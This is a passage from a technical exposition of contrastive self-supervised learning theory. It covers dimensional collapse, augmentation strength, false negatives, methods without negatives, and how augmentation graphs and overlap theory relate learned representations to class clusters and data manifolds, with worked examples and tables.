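$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^T.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the other view of $x_i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability the loss assigns to sample $j$ being the match for anchor $i$, with $\alpha_{ii}$ for the true positive. $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different samples differ in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ measures how much augmentations move a sample. The two are comparable because, for each anchor, the weights in both sums add up to $1-\alpha_{ii}$.

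If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. The matrix $W$ grows exponentially along directions in which samples differ more than augmentations do, and it shrinks towards zero along directions in which augmentations differ more.

Describe each picture of the coloured object by two numbers, one for shape and one for hue, that vary independently. Suppose the sums give the following values:

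- For shape, samples differ by 2.0 and augmentations by 0, since no augmentation changes a heart into a square. $X$ is 2.0, and the weight on shape grows like $e^{2t}$.
- For hue, samples differ by 0.5, but strong colour distortion moves the hue by 0.8. $X$ is −0.3, so the weight on hue shrinks like $e^{-0.3t}$ and has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value by $t = 10$.

With a weak distortion that moves the hue by only 0.1, $X$ for hue would be 0.4, and the linear model would still represent hue even though every augmentation changes it. In the content and style theorem, any change in hue is enough to remove it. The encoder there has only as many outputs as there are content variables, whereas the linear model has room for both features. Real networks also have spare dimensions, so how strongly an augmentation changes a feature matters as well as whether it does.

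Jing and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs and noise along eight of the dimensions. They caution that in nonlinear networks, whether an augmentation counts as strong will depend on more complicated properties, including how the augmentations relate to the data manifold.

Collapse can also happen when augmentations are weak. In a network with two matrices, $z = W_2W_1x$, and $X$ positive in every direction, a single-layer network would keep everything. But Jing and colleagues proved that the two matrices gradually line up, so that each direction has one strength in the first layer, $\sigma_1$, and one in the second, $\sigma_2$. These then change according to

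$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,c, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,c,$$

where $c$ is the value of $X$ in that direction. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones. For instance, if $c = 1$ and both layers start with the same strength, a direction that starts at 0.5 reaches 2.24 by $t = 1.9$, while one that starts at 0.1 has only reached 0.102. This preference for a few strong directions is called implicit regularisation, because it comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the loss. So a network may use very little of a feature because it started out weak, even if no augmentation touched it.

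Where the collapse happens matters for anyone who uses the encoder. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that methods show varying amounts of dimensional collapse after the projector and none before it. When Jing and colleagues removed the projector from SimCLR, the collapse occurred in the representation itself. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5% without a projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one. Jing and colleagues also applied the loss to only part of the representation, without a projector, and got 62.7%. Their theory explains the linear projector's benefit, but they say it does not fully explain why a nonlinear one does better.

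### Augmentation strength and the tangent plane

Cosentino and colleagues, whose 2022 experiment showed that strong augmentations make the projector more invariant than the encoder, connected this collapse to the data manifold. They used a linear projector with weights $W$ and wrote $h_i^{(1)}$ and $h_i^{(2)}$ for the encoder's representations of the two views of picture $i$. Their version of InfoNCE leaves the positive out of the denominator, which then has $2(N-1)$ terms for a batch of $N$ pictures. None of these terms is larger than the one for the nearest negative, $\tilde h_i^\star$, so replacing them all with that one gives an upper bound:

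$$\mathcal{L} \le \frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_i\left[-\mathrm{sim}\big(W^Th_i^{(1)}, W^Th_i^{(2)}\big) + \mathrm{sim}\big(W^Th_i^{(1)}, W^T\tilde h_i^\star\big)\right] + \log 2(N-1).$$

The first similarity is the invariance term, and the second is the repulsion term. In five training runs, the bound and the actual loss behaved similarly.

The invariance term explains why the projector collapses. If an augmentation moves the representation from $h$ to $h + v$, the projector can make the two outputs agree by sending $v$ to zero. (It could also let $v$ change only the output's length, which cosine similarity ignores.) The more independent directions the augmentations produce, the fewer directions the projector can keep.

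Augmentation strength then acts like a weight between the two terms. If the augmentation does nothing, the two views are identical, the invariance term is at its minimum, and only the repulsion has any effect. Stronger augmentation makes the invariance term contribute more. Cosentino and colleagues argue that if the repulsion dominates, the projector sends each picture and its nearest neighbour in opposite directions, which gives no information about the manifold.

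The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three strengths of augmentation. At every strength, a fifth of the views were also converted to greyscale.

| | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image kept by a crop | 90–100% | 50–100% | 8–100% |
| Strength of colour distortion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal flips | no | yes | yes |

The projector kept its rank, the number of independent directions it uses, with small augmentations but lost rank with stronger ones. Yet the encoder's representation was better when the projector had collapsed substantially, and the large augmentation setting gave the best representation on this dataset. The encoder's outputs spanned nearly all of their 512 dimensions at every augmentation strength.

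Their explanation involves the difference $\delta h_i = h_i^{(2)} - \tilde h_i^\star$ between a positive view and the nearest negative. The bound is low when the projector keeps these differences, and the share of their variation that the projector missed did drop sharply early in training. If the nearest negative is a true neighbour on the manifold, the line joining the two points runs roughly along the surface, so many such differences together give a noisy estimate of the tangent plane, the flat space that best matches the manifold near a point. If the nearest negative is an unrelated picture, the difference is an arbitrary direction.

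Cosentino and colleagues checked how often the positive view and the nearest negative had the same class label. Agreement rose during training at every augmentation strength. With small augmentations it levelled off after a couple of hundred epochs, while with large ones it was still rising after 500 and ended up highest. On this account, strong augmentations help because they bring together images of the same class, and the projector then discards whatever lies outside the estimated tangent plane.

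The evidence for the last step is indirect. A shared label shows that two pictures belong to the same category, but not that the line between them is tangent to the manifold, and nobody knows the true tangent plane for photographs. The experiment supports the neighbourhood sense of capture more than a literal estimate of the manifold's shape. It also used one small network and a linear projector. For nonlinear projectors, the paper argues that the same fitting happens separately in many small regions, so the encoder doesn't have to flatten the whole manifold into one plane.

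### Pushing apart pictures that belong together

A negative pair is a false negative when it comes from two pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two photographs of dogs, or the red heart and the slightly more orange one. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting conflict, in which training pulls the representation of a dog's head towards that of the same dog's fur while pushing it away from that of another dog's similar fur.

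They measured how much this matters on ImageNet. A batch of 4,096 pictures gives each anchor 8,190 negatives, of which about eight should belong to the anchor's own class if all 1,000 classes are equally common. Removing the two negatives judged most likely to share the anchor's class changed accuracy by up to one percentage point. To find likely same-class negatives without labels, they compared each negative with several extra views of the anchor's picture, because another dog's head may resemble some views of the first dog more than others. This identified same-class pictures with about 40% accuracy. In their main comparison, SimCLR scored 66.4%, removing the identified negatives raised this to 67.4%, and treating them as extra positives raised it to 68.2%. Treating them as positives was also more sensitive to mistakes in identifying them, and without the extra views it did worse than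 plain SimCLR.

False negatives become a bigger problem as the encoder improves. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) found that, among the 1,024 negatives most similar to each anchor in the learned representation, the share from the anchor's own class kept rising during training. Low temperatures concentrate the repulsion on these similar negatives. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) still lists removing false negatives, attracting them and reweighting the loss as the available remedies.

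Would fewer negatives help, then? In 2019, *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* argued that they could, because with many negatives some will almost certainly share the anchor's class. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, refined this into a trade-off. With $N$ equally common classes and $k$ negatives, the probability of at least one such collision is

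$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k,$$

which is 65% for ten classes and ten negatives. But with few negatives, most classes are missing from any given comparison, so the encoder gets little practice in telling them apart. Their upper bound on the later classification error is lowest when $k$ is roughly equal to the number of classes.

Their language results were consistent with this, but in their vision experiments the number of negatives sometimes had little effect on accuracy. They also noted that earlier evidence for using many negatives is hard to interpret, because SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, so a larger $k$ also means a larger batch.

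Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, objected that an upper bound can get worse without the encoder getting worse. Ash and colleagues had also constructed two encoders whose ranking under the loss changes with the number of negatives, but neither minimises the loss. Using the same model, with classes that are equally common and don't overlap, Awasthi and colleagues proved that the encoder that minimises the loss maps each class to its own point, and that its classification performance doesn't fall as the number of negatives increases. They suggest that if more negatives hurt in practice, the cause may be the optimiser, the finite dataset or the network's architecture.

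This result depends on how the model generates positive pairs. It draws two independent samples from the same class, such as photographs of two different dogs, so the positives directly counteract the false negatives. Augmentation instead produces two views of the same photograph. The theorem shows that false negatives need not do harm when the positives connect a whole class, but it doesn't establish how well augmentations connect one.

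### Repelling whole sets of views

InfoNCE compares points, though the augmentations of a picture produce a whole set of them. Zhang, Heeger and Martiniani (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing*, built a method called CLAMP that repels the sets directly. It makes several views of each picture (four in the main experiments) and treats their outputs as a rough ellipsoid with a centre $Z_i$ and a radius

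$$r_i = r_s\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda_i)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of views, $\Lambda_i$ is their covariance matrix, whose trace measures how widely they scatter, and $r_s$ is a chosen scale. Two sets interact only if they overlap, that is, if the distance between their centres is less than $r_i + r_j$. The penalty is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{\lVert Z_i - Z_j\rVert}{r_i + r_j}\right)^2,$$

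and the loss is the logarithm of the sum over all pairs. The idea comes from the physics of packed particles, which repel each other only on contact.

If two sets have centres 0.6 apart and radii of 0.5, the penalty is 0.16. It drops to zero if the centres move to a distance of 1 or if both radii shrink to 0.3. A single repulsive term therefore produces both alignment and separation, with no explicit pull between positive pairs. Shrinking all the outputs together doesn't change the penalty, which depends only on distance relative to size. Unlike InfoNCE, CLAMP stops pushing two pictures apart once their sets no longer overlap.

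On the 100-category subset of ImageNet, CLAMP reached 84.0%, the highest score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, although some competing scores came from a smaller network. On full ImageNet it reached 69.2%, behind the best methods.

The arrangement of the sets is more informative about the manifold than the accuracy is. After training on CIFAR-10, the distances between sets and their relative orientations clearly depended on whether the pictures came from the same class. Sets from different classes were almost perpendicular. Class clusters emerged even though the loss treats every picture as its own class and contains only repulsion. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a physical mixture separating into phases, and leave the explanation to future theory.

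### Doing without negatives

Repulsion between samples is not the only way to keep outputs spread out. VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, compares the dimensions of the outputs instead of comparing different pictures. Its loss has three parts:

- The invariance term is the squared distance between the two views of a picture.
- The variance term penalises any output dimension whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1. A constant encoder has a standard deviation of zero everywhere, so this term prevents full collapse.
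- The covariance term penalises correlations between dimensions. If two dimensions always carry the same information, the penalty is high, so this term counteracts dimensional collapse.

Despite appearances, this is close to repelling negatives. Put the outputs for a batch into a table with one row $z_i$ per sample and one column per dimension. Then

$$\sum_{i,j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^2 = \sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_i z_{ia}z_{ib}\Big)^2,$$

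because both sides expand into the same sum of products $z_{ia}z_{ja}z_{ib}z_{jb}$. The left side adds up squared similarities between samples, and the right side adds up squared products between dimensions. For example, the three outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) give 5 on both sides.

Making different samples perpendicular is the same as making different dimensions uncorrelated, apart from the terms that compare a sample or a dimension with itself. Garrido, Chen and colleagues used this identity in 2022 to show that the two families of methods are closely related.

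However, the identity applies to squared similarities, while InfoNCE uses exponentials of similarities. Squaring treats negative pairs with similarities of 0.5 and −0.5 alike, but InfoNCE repels the pair at 0.5 much more strongly. The identity therefore doesn't capture InfoNCE's concentration on near neighbours, which is controlled by temperature and which Wang and Liu found essential for InfoNCE.

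BYOL (Grill and colleagues, 2020) has no spreading term. It uses two copies of the network. The first has a small extra network at the end, the predictor, and learns to predict the second copy's output for the other view. Gradients don't flow into the second copy, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first copy's weights. A constant output would still minimize the loss, so something about the way training proceeds must prevent collapse. Jing and colleagues cite an analysis by Tian and colleagues (2021), which found that during training the predictor's main directions line up with those in which its inputs vary, and that this plays a key part in preventing full collapse.

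The methods without negatives do at least as well as SimCLR. These are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet after 100 epochs, which Zhang and colleagues gathered from the best available results for each earlier method:

| Method | What keeps the outputs apart | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Repulsion between negative pairs | 66.5 |
| VICReg | Penalties on variance and covariance | 68.7 |
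| CLAMP | Repulsion between sets of views | 69.2 |
| BYOL | Predictor and slowly changing copy | 69.3 |

The training recipes differed, so small differences between these scores mean little. But the scores do show that an encoder can learn useful features without negative pairs, as long as something else prevents collapse.

Most of these methods estimate the spread of the outputs from a single batch, which may be a poor sample of the dataset. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, measured this problem for SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the distribution of outputs towards a Gaussian. In small batches, the penalty could even push an output against the direction calculated from the full dataset. Their method instead uses the whole dataset to compute well-spread targets at regular intervals, one for each picture, and pulls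 each output towards its target. A contrastive version raised linear-probe accuracy on two-dimensional biomedical images to 70.1%, from 63.6% with SimCLR. On natural images, linear-probe accuracy barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.5%, though the accuracy of a five-nearest-neighbour classifier rose from 50.2% to 52.5%. The gains were largest with small batches.

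## How do overlapping augmentations link different samples?

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues that false negatives do no harm relies on a model in which a positive pair can show two different dogs. With augmentation, both views come from one photograph, so the loss never pulls two dogs together directly, but it can do so indirectly. Suppose tight crops of a terrier photograph and a spaniel photograph give almost the same patch of brown fur. Training pulls the other views of both dogs towards that patch. The spaniel may share a different view with a third dog, which shares one with a fourth. Chains like this could link all pictures of dogs.

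An exactly invariant encoder would give the same output to every picture in a chain linked by overlapping augmentations. Trained encoders are only approximately invariant, and contrastive training also pushes the outputs of negative pairs apart, so how they arrange the pictures depends on which ones are linked and how strongly.

### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, described these links with a graph. Its nodes are all the views that could ever occur. The edge between views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

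$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\right],$$

where $\bar x$ is a random original picture and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that the augmentation turns it into $x$. The weight is therefore the probability that a random positive pair consists of $x$ and $x'$. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of almost zero, because hardly any photograph yields both. Two very different French bulldogs may have no edge between them either, but a sequence of bulldogs, each closely resembling the next, can still connect them.

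Suppose there are only four views: a wheel, a windscreen, a dog's head and a dog's tail. There are four kinds of photograph, and a random crop of each kind is equally likely to give either of two views.

| Photograph | Share of all photographs | What a crop shows |
|---|---|---|
| A car | 40% | Wheel or windscreen |
| A dog | 40% | Head or tail |
| A dog beside a car | 10% | Wheel or head |
| A dog inside a car | 10% | Windscreen or tail |

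Four out of five wheel crops come from plain photographs of cars. The partner of a wheel crop is another wheel with probability 0.5, a windscreen with probability 0.4 and a dog's head with probability 0.1. Every other view follows the same pattern, which gives the matrix

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

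with rows and columns in the order wheel, windscreen, head, tail. The graph has a car cluster and a dog cluster, with weak links between them.

### A loss that factorises the graph

In general, HaoChen and colleagues scale each weight by the total weights $w_x = \sum_{x'} w_{xx'}$ of the two views, so that $\bar A_{xx'} = w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. They then look for a vector $u_x$ for each view whose inner products reproduce this matrix as closely as possible:

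$$\min_u \sum_{x,x'}\left(\bar A_{xx'} - u_x\cdot u_{x'}\right)^2.$$

Now write $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ and multiply out the square. The first part, $\bar A_{xx'}^2$, doesn't depend on $f$. The middle part becomes $-2\sum w_{xx'}f(x)\cdot f(x')$, which is an average over positive pairs because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing that pair. The last part becomes $\sum w_x w_{x'}(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2$, an average over two independently drawn views, or negatives. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss:

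$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

The spectral contrastive loss resembles InfoNCE but uses squares in place of the logarithm and exponentials, so it lacks the temperature that makes InfoNCE weight near neighbours more heavily. In experiments published in 2021, it still matched or beat several strong methods on standard image datasets.

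A classical theorem gives the minimiser. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. The best approximation with $k$-dimensional vectors uses the $k$ eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ with the largest eigenvalues $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_k$. So, up to a rotation that makes no difference to a linear probe,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_x}}\left(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,v_1(x),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\gamma_k}\,v_k(x)\right).$$

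These are the eigenvectors for the cars and dogs, showing only the signs because all entries have the same size:

| Eigenvalue | Wheel | Windscreen | Head | Tail | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | Nothing |
| 0.8 | + | + | − | − | Cars from dogs |
| 0.2 | + | − | + | − | Wheel and head from windscreen and tail |
| 0 | + | − | − | + | Wheel and tail from windscreen and head |

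Each eigenvalue here is the probability that the two members of a positive pair have the same sign, minus the probability that they have opposite signs. The two members are both cars or both dogs with probability 0.9, so the eigenvalue for car versus dog is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

An encoder with two output numbers keeps the top two patterns. It sends wheels and windscreens to (1, 0.89) and heads and tails to (1, −0.89), so it separates the clusters but drops every difference within them. Its loss is −1.64, whereas an encoder that grouped wheels with heads would have a loss of at least −1.04. With a third output, the loss-minimising encoder would also distinguish a wheel from a windscreen, but on a smaller scale (±0.45). The number of outputs therefore partly determines how much structure within a cluster survives.

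Changing the graph changes what the encoder learns, because the encoder is not given categories such as "car". If most photographs showed a dog with a car, so that a wheel was paired with a head with probability 0.4 and with a windscreen with probability 0.1, the eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 would swap patterns and the same encoder would group wheels with heads.

Without any links, each photograph yields only one view, $\bar A$ is the identity matrix, and all four eigenvalues are 1. The graph then has no information about which views belong together, so any two perpendicular patterns minimise the loss, and splitting cars from dogs is no better than splitting wheels and heads from windscreens and tails. The minimum loss is −2, lower than the −1.64 of the graph with links, so a lower loss doesn't imply a better representation when the augmentations differ.

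### From local links to a global shape

Chains of links can reveal continuous structure as well as clusters, which are the simplest case. Suppose the heart comes in twelve hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel, and an augmentation gives each picture one of two neighbouring hues with equal probability. A view's positive partner then has the same hue with probability 0.5 and each adjacent hue with probability 0.25. The matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi j/12)$ for $j = 0, 1, \dots, 11$. The largest is 1, and its eigenvector is constant. The next two are both 0.93, and their eigenvectors are a cosine wave and a sine wave around the colour wheel.

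An encoder with three outputs therefore arranges the hues on a circle in the right order, even though no augmentation moves a hue by more than one step. This captures the manifold in the neighbourhood sense, and here it also gives a usable coordinate. The result depends on weak augmentation, because if the augmentation redrew the hue completely, every eigenvalue except the first would be zero and the encoder would drop hue. It also depends on the encoder not being exactly invariant, since exact invariance would merge the entire circle into one point.

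### What the graph guarantees

For classification, HaoChen and colleagues proved a bound on the error of a linear probe. It uses the conductance of a set of views $S$, which is the probability that a view drawn from $S$ has a positive partner outside it:

$$\phi(S) = P\left(x^+ \notin S \mid x \in S\right).$$

In the example, the two car views together have conductance 0.1, and the wheel on its own has 0.5. A low value marks a cluster. The guarantee needs four assumptions:

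1. The graph has at most $m$ clusters. However one divides the views into $m+1$ sets, at least one set has conductance $\rho$ or more.
2. A single view usually reveals the label of the original picture. Some classifier can guess the label from the view with an error of at most $\alpha$.
3. The network can represent at least one minimiser of the loss.
4. The representation has more than $2m$ dimensions, and at least twice as many as there are classes.

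The error of the best linear probe on a minimiser is then at most $\tilde O(\alpha/\rho^2)$, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If those factors were 1, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$ would give an error of at most 1%, while $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.01$ would give a bound of 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The proof shows why links matter. Treat the labels as a pattern on the graph, with 1 for car views and 0 for dog views. If positive pairs rarely have different labels, this pattern is nearly constant along the edges. The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change a lot along the edges, so a nearly constant pattern can contain little of them. When all views are equally common, a linear function of the top $k$ eigenvectors fits the labels with a mean squared error of at most

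$$\frac{P(\text{a positive pair has different labels})}{2\,(1-\gamma_{k+1})}.$$

For cars and dogs with $k = 2$, this is $0.1/(2\times 0.8)$, or about 0.06, while the actual error is zero. Cheeger's inequality, a result from graph theory, then lets us replace the eigenvalue with the conductance.

A single label can cover several clusters. If each breed of dog forms its own cluster, the theorem still applies to the label "dog", as long as the representation has enough dimensions for all the breeds. The theorem also allows the two views in a pair to be arbitrarily similar. Earlier theories assumed that the views were independent given the class, which is false for two crops of the same photograph.

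HaoChen and colleagues also applied the theorem to data on several curved manifolds, with a little random noise as the only augmentation. The manifolds may be wider than the gaps between them, so sorting points by distance alone would fail. The linear probe still identifies which manifold a point came from, because the noise links neighbouring points all along each manifold and almost never links points on different ones. The theorem gives no guarantee about a point's position within its manifold.

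The argument so far concerns the graph of every view that could occur. Two pictures in a real training set almost never yield the same view, so the graph of the training set alone has almost no links between pictures. HaoChen and colleagues therefore assume a network of limited complexity. Such a network can't fit the training pictures in arbitrary ways, so minimising the loss on enough of them nearly minimises it on the full graph. Showing that the two graphs resemble each other would require a number of pictures that grows exponentially with the dimension.

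### The link to older manifold learning

Using a graph's eigenvectors as a representation is much older than contrastive learning. Laplacian eigenmaps, which Belkin and Niyogi published in 2003, connects each sample to its nearest neighbours and looks for outputs that change as little as possible along the edges. For a matrix $G$ of links and a table $Z$ of outputs, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\lVert Z_i - Z_j\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(Z^T(D-G)Z\right),$$

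where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each sample's total links. A further condition keeps the outputs varied and uncorrelated, which rules out collapse.

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, pointed out that the left side is VICReg's invariance term if two views are linked whenever they form a positive pair. If the variance and covariance penalties must be exactly zero, VICReg and Laplacian eigenmaps have the same solution. They also matched a simplified version of SimCLR's loss to a method related to ISOMAP, which preserves distances measured along the manifold. They matched Barlow Twins to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the features of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly.

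The differences between these methods matter most when the positive pairs suit a later task poorly. At their optimum, SimCLR and Barlow Twins produce no more independent dimensions than the graph has, while VICReg can keep extra ones if its invariance term has a low weight. Balestriero and LeCun therefore recommend VICReg with a small invariance weight when the pairs don't fit the task. When the pairs do fit, a linear probe on any of these methods' representations solves the task perfectly, at least on the samples in the graph.

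This equivalence is limited evidence for manifold learning because the graphs differ. Laplacian eigenmaps connects *different* samples that lie close together, and those edges encode the shape of the manifold. With 1,000 pictures and two views of each, standard augmentation gives 1,000 separate pairs and no edges between pictures. The sum in the formula is then zero for any arrangement of the pictures, even the arbitrary code, as long as the two views of each picture coincide. The mathematics of manifold learning still applies, but the information about neighbours has to come from overlap in the full population or from the network itself.

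Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, starting from a method for drawing maps of data. Stochastic neighbour embedding uses distances in the input space to calculate the probability that each sample is a neighbour of each other sample, then arranges the outputs to reproduce those probabilities. SimCLR's loss has the same form, but the neighbour probability is 1 for the other view of the same picture and 0 for everything else. Hu and colleagues proved that using Gaussian noise as the augmentation gives the same neighbours as ordinary pixel distance. A shifted digit is far from the original by that measure, which is why Hadsell and colleagues needed shifted copies in their pairs. Augmentations like cropping and recolouring are useful because they define closeness differently.

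### Invariance with distances added

Wang (2023), in *Augmentation Invariant Manifold Learning*, proposed a method that uses both sources of information, and proved what it recovers. The theory assumes that the data manifold is a product,

$$\mathcal{M} = T(\mathcal{N}_s \times \mathcal{N}_v),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_s$ holds the factors of interest, $\mathcal{N}_v$ holds the factors that augmentation changes, and $T$ places the product in the input space without distorting distances along it. An augmentation keeps a sample's position $\phi$ on $\mathcal{N}_s$ and redraws its position $\psi$ on $\mathcal{N}_v$ at random. For the hearts, $\phi$ could be the size and $\psi$ the hue and location.

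The algorithm makes $n$ views $X_{i,1},\dots,X_{i,n}$ of each sample and links two *different* samples $i$ and $i'$ with the weight

$$W_{i,i'} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,j'}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert X_{i,j}-X_{i',j'}\rVert^2}{t}\right),$$

where $t$ sets the range of the links. The weight is large if some views of the two samples lie close together in the input space. Laplacian eigenmaps then runs on these weights, with one output per sample, which makes the representation invariant by construction.

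Wang proved that, as the number of samples grows and $t$ shrinks at the right rate, the calculation converges to the Laplace–Beltrami operator on $\mathcal{N}_s$. Its eigenfunctions are the natural waves on a curved space, such as the sine and cosine on the circle of hues. So the representation captures the geometry of $\mathcal{N}_s$ and doesn't depend on $\mathcal{N}_v$. In a demonstration on a doughnut-shaped surface, with 400 samples and three views of each, the first two outputs recovered the circle of interest and didn't depend on the other circle.

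This helps a classifier that looks up the most similar labelled samples, if the label depends only on $\phi$. Its excess error after $s$ labelled samples shrinks like

$$s^{-a(1+b)/(2a+d)} \quad\text{on the raw data, and}\quad s^{-a(1+b)/(2a+d_s)} \quad\text{on the representation.}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how smoothly the label probabilities vary and how rarely they are nearly tied. The whole manifold has dimension $d$, and its invariant part $\mathcal{N}_s$ has dimension $d_s$. With $a = b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $d_s = 1$, using a thousand times as many labels cuts the excess error by a factor of 10 on the raw data and 100 on the representation.

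*On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, 2024) extends the model to several manifolds, one for each subclass. With $n$ unlabelled samples, a representation learned without augmentation can separate the manifolds linearly only if the gap between them is much larger than $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. Augmentation lowers the requirement to $(\log n/n)^{1/d_s}$, and no method can do fundamentally better in either case. For a million samples, these quantities are about 0.06 when $d = 4$ and 0.004 when $d_s = 2$.

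The two papers come closest to proving that augmentation reveals the shape of the data manifold, but the shape comes from the distances between different samples. Invariance only removes $\mathcal{N}_v$. SimCLR pushes different samples apart, whereas the trainable version of Wang's method pulls them together if their views are close. The model is also idealised, because it assumes that augmentation redraws a separate set of factors and leaves all others unchanged, which crops and colour distortion don't do. Even the size of the heart violates the theory's requirement that manifolds have no edges, because size has a smallest and a largest value.

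### Overlap theory

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, developed a guarantee for InfoNCE itself. Their graph has original pictures as nodes, and an edge joins two pictures if some augmentation of one equals some augmentation of the other. They assume that:

- two views of a picture have different labels with a probability of at most $\alpha$;
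- within each class, a path of edges connects any two pictures;
- the encoder places the two views of every positive pair within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other.

The proof follows the chain from terrier to spaniel. If it takes at most $D$ links to get from any picture in a class to any other, each link adds at most $\varepsilon$, so two pictures of the same class have outputs at most $D\varepsilon$ apart. With $M$ negatives, this leads to

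$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where both losses are rescaled so that the numbers of classes and negatives don't matter, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the loss of a classifier that compares each output with the class averages. There is a similar lower bound.

With $D = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $M = 4{,}096$ and no label changes, the additional terms add up to 0.34. If 1% of positive pairs have different labels, the terms add up to 0.74. The rescaled classification loss lies between −2 and 2, so even rare label changes weaken the guarantee considerably.

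The bound is tightest at $\varepsilon = 0$, where every class collapses to a single point. This is ideal for predicting the class but discards all other information about the manifold. The theory therefore explains why classes form clusters, but it supports the neighbourhood sense of capture only at the level of whole classes.

Zhang, Wang and Wang analysed how augmentation strength affects the links between samples, using classes of points on a sphere and random noise of strength $r$ as the augmentation. When $r$ is smaller than the distance between the closest points, no points are linked. As $r$ grows, links form and eventually join each class together. Once $r$ reaches half the distance between class centres, different classes begin to overlap. In a simulation with two classes in three dimensions, accuracy was highest at $r = 0.5$, when any two points of a class were at most two links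 apart and no links crossed between classes. With stronger noise, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

Simple noise is less able to link samples of the same class in high dimensions. The typical gap between neighbouring points shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, so in 30 dimensions it takes about a billion times as many points to halve the gap. Noise strong enough to bridge the gaps would usually ruin the image. Zhang, Wang and Wang give this as the reason practical methods use crops and colour changes.

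The corresponding experiment on CIFAR-10 dates from *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), the conference paper that the 2025 article extends. It varied only the share of the image that a crop keeps:

| Share of the image kept | Links between pictures | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Few, all within classes | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% within classes | 75% |
| 1–3% | 87.6% between classes | 29% |

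The accuracies support the idea that augmentation can be too weak or too strong. The links are less direct evidence. Because nobody can check every possible view of a picture, the researchers made 20 views of each and linked two pictures when their closest views were similar enough in the representation of an already trained network. Such a network tends to place pictures of the same class close together anyway, so the measured links partly reflect what the network had learned.

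### Measuring overlap without labels

Zhang, Wang and Wang turned the same idea into a score that needs no labels. For each view, they compare the distance to the *farthest* view of the same picture with the distance to the *nearest* view of any other picture. If the other picture's view is at least as close, the view counts as confused. The share of confused views is the average confusion rate (ACR). They then compare an encoder before and after training:

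$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1-\text{ACR}_{\text{after}}}{1-\text{ACR}_{\text{before}}}.$$

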